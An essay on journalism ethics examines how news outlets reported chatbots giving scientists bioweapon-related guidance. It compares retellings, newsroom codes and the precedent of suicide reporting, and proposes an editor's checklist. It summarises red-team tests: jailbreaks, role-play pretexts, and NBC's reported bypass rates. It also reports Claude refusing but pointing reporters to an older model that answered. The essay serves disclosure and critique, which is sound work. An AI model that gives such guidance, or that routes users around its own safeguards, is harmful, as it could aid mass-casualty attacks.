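A Wall Street Journal investigation in July, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, gives the hope better support. Since the previous summer, hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some had received guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, as the law does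 not require it to. So the company had known about the problem for months without fully solving it. Some people had asked these questions long before the Times article, which makes it less likely that the article gave many of them the idea, but this doesn't rule out its giving the idea to a rare, skilled reader who had never considered it.

To put pressure on a company, the public needs its name and some idea of how badly its safeguards failed. An attacker would be more interested in other details, mainly the organism, the target and the method. Relman's confidentiality agreement therefore kept the public from learning what it most needed to know, the company's name. Alexe (2026) handled this better in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, which reports a small test she ran that summer. She named the chatbot and published screenshots of its answers with the sensitive parts redacted.

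### What the retellings kept

Ground News (2026) counted 17 articles about the story and mistakenly credited a different website with breaking it. AI Directory, a site that lists AI products, wrongly said there was no credible public reporting that scientists had given the Times such transcripts.

Few of the retellings kept the statement that a major attack was unlikely. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* includes it in the second paragraph. SarkariForms' *‘Deviousness and cunning’*, a repost of an article from the business magazine Inc., includes it near the end. Wilkins's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* includes it only in the last paragraph. When Inc. asked the companies for new statements, Google said the answers "lack actionable specificity", nearly the opposite of Wilkins's headline.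 Readers who have not seen the transcripts cannot tell which is right.

Wilkins also writes that Relman withheld the company's name for fear of inspiring an attack, which presents a contractual obligation as a safety precaution. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2026) misreports more than a dozen conversations as "more than a dozen experts" and rewrites Relman's best-known remark in words he did not use. The Post Millennial's *Scientist reveals AI chatbot gave him instructions* exaggerates the threat by adding "genocidal" in the headline. It also makes the company look better by mentioning its new safeguards without Relman's view that they were insufficient.

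SFist (2026) keeps the point that an attacker would still need a lot of expertise. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) leaves out both that point and the companies' denials, and says in a second headline that chatbots are "quietly teaching" people to build bioweapons. The MIT Media Lab posted only the passages about Esvelt, its own researcher. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an entry in a database of AI harms, has an AI-generated summary that classifies the story as an "incident" rather than a hazard. The summary treats the scientists' tests and an arrest in India that the Times had mentioned as evidence that harm had already happened.

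| Retelling | Says a major attack is unlikely | Reports a company's denial |
|---|---|---|
| Ynet | Yes | Yes |
| SarkariForms | Yes | Yes |
| Wilkins | Yes, at the end | Yes |
| SFist | No | Yes |
| Alexe | No | Yes |
| StrategyPage | No | Yes, Anthropic's |
| Newser | No | No |
| The Post Millennial | No | No |
| OECD | No | No |
| MIT Media Lab excerpt from Dance | No | No |

Six of the ten kept a denial, but only three kept the statement of likelihood. The denials came from companies, and some were lively quotations, which are easy to copy. The statement of likelihood was half a sentence attributed to "most experts". A reporter who wants a caveat to be kept could ask a named expert to say it memorably.

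### What newsroom codes cover

British broadcasting rules address a similar problem. Ofcom's *Section three*, part of its Broadcasting Code, bars descriptions of criminal techniques with "essential details" that could enable a crime, unless they are editorially justified. The BBC's *Section 8* also requires that such detail be in the public interest. When Ofcom consulted on its code, Capital Radio objected that a ban on enabling crime could cover a guest who mentions on air that he is going on holiday, since a burglar might be listening. The objection is a little far-fetched, but it shows why the rule depends on the word "essential". A detail about biological weapons may be essential to one listener even if it is useless to almost everyone else.

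Newspapers have less guidance. The Editors' Code of Practice, which most British newspapers follow, has a clause against excessive detail about methods of suicide but no equivalent for weapons. The American Society of Professional Journalists asks its members to balance the public's need for information against potential harm, without saying how.

Scientists have more specific guidance. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that 32 journal editors had proposed withholding data that could help someone develop biological weapons, while keeping enough detail for other scientists to check the work. Newsrooms can borrow coordinated disclosure from software researchers, who report a flaw to the developer before publishing the details. In *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), NBC News described a test in which journalists used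 a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a chatbot's safety rules. They sent their findings to OpenAI and withheld the prompt's wording because several models were still vulnerable.

Most newsroom policies on AI concern journalists' own use of it. No widely adopted code seems to cover reporting on dangerous AI capabilities, so editors decide case by case, as the Times did when Relman asked it to leave out a name.

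### The precedent of suicide reporting

Researchers have studied imitation of news reports most thoroughly in the case of suicide. In a 2020 meta-analysis in the medical journal *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by an average of 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect. The studies were observational, so other causes may explain some of the rise, but the larger increase for the same method is what one would expect if people were imitating what they read.

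The World Health Organization therefore advises journalists on how to report suicide rather than asking them to avoid it. Its media guidance, updated in 2023, advises them to leave out the method and place, avoid sensational headlines, and tell readers where to find help. It also encourages stories about people who got through a crisis. In Vienna, suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% within six months after newspapers adopted similar guidelines in 1987. That is a large drop, though the numbers were small and came from only one city.

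Suicide reporting is an imperfect comparison for AI reporting. More than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, so researchers can detect a change of a few per cent. The Times counted only a few dozen biological attacks since 1970, all fairly small, so nobody will be able to measure whether an article made another more likely. A person in crisis may need nothing beyond what a report describes, whereas a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials and skill. Silence about AI can also leave in place a fault that a company could have repaired quickly, which is rarely true of silence about a suicide method.

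Two parts of the guidance still apply: reporting the problem without the method, and reporting failed attempts, which are the equivalent here of people getting through a crisis. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving one toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. That record may discourage imitators, provided the reporter doesn't explain what each plotter did wrong.

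### A checklist, applied to the Times

These codes and precedents suggest five questions for an editor:

1. What did the AI system add to what a web search would have found?
2. Who arranged and paid for the test, and how did they choose the examples?
3. Has anyone fixed the flaw?
4. Which details does the public need?
5. How much of the uncertainty belongs in the headline?

#### The web-search baseline

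The Times is weakest on the first question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "uplift" as what a model adds to an adversary's ability beyond other public sources, such as web searches. A transcript shows that a model will answer, but not that it provides uplift, because nobody tried to get the same answer without the model. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers for NBC News. She found that many individual steps looked correct but seemed to come from different sources and would probably not work together.

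Controlled studies have tested whether chatbots help people more than the internet alone, and their results vary. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), early tests by OpenAI and RAND found no statistically significant benefit from using AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the chatbot group got further through most of the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

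Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Chatbots evidently helped novices much more with these problems than with laboratory work. Both studies used models from 2025, so they may understate how much current models help.

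The Times mentioned research of this kind, including a company-backed study that was probably Hong's trial. It could also have run a rough comparison itself by asking a biologist with a search engine to spend an afternoon on the same questions. The seven experts could then have graded both sets of answers without knowing which came from a chatbot.

#### Who ran the test

The Times did much better at disclosing its sources' interests and its own. It told readers that a company had hired Relman, that Esvelt had consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the Times was suing OpenAI over copyright. If a grant had paid for the reporting, the newspaper should have disclosed that too.

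It did not report how many conversations the scientists had held to obtain these dozen or so. Esvelt, who has warned about biological risks for years, sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, which is a legitimate way to test a safeguard. But without the total, readers can't tell whether the models failed routinely or once in a thousand attempts. NBC News reported how often its jailbreak worked. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, but the jailbreak succeeded 93% of the time on the older o4-mini and 243 times out of 250 on two models that anyone can download.

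#### Whether the flaw is fixed

The Times report described some flaws that were still unfixed. When its reporters asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, it refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said this was deliberate, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. The article revealed little by describing this weakness, since anyone who asked Claude the same question would have seen the same suggestion, though a security researcher might object to publishing it before it was fixed. The Times sensibly did not print the wording of the jailbreak it had used on ChatGPT.

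Nobody can recall the downloadable models that NBC News tested, so for those a newsroom should plan to withhold the wording for good.

#### Which details the public needs

An editor can decide whether to print a detail by asking whether readers would judge the company, or a bill in Congress, any differently without it. Readers don't need the name of Relman's pathogen to make those judgments, and the Times was right to omit it. They also don't need the means of spreading an agent from one of Esvelt's conversations, yet the Times printed it and several retellings repeated it. They do need the company's name, the age of the model and whether the public could use it.

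The best objection to leaving out details is that the story looks like scaremongering, especially to readers who already think such warnings are advertising. Reporting how the seven experts were split would answer this better than an exotic detail, because readers can't tell whether the detail would work. Approved researchers could also see the full transcripts, just as tiered access lets them see sensitive data.

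#### The headline

The phrase "told scientists how to make biological weapons" suggests that the instructions work. But nobody made a weapon from these conversations, and the scientist who obtained the longest set of instructions, 8,000 words, said it was not entirely accurate. The Times was more careful in a September article by Volz, which another newspaper printed under the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The headline says "possible" because Anthropic could not tell whether the users' research was legitimate.

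A headline for the April report might have been "Chatbots gave scientists detailed advice on biological weapons, but using it would take expertise". The first paragraph could then have given the likelihood of an attack, which appeared in the seventh, and explained why an unlikely attack still matters. A retelling that leaves out either one misinforms readers. Biological agents account for 0.02% of past terrorist attacks, according to a medical study that Fortune cites, but the Times also reported that one effective weapon could kill millions of people.
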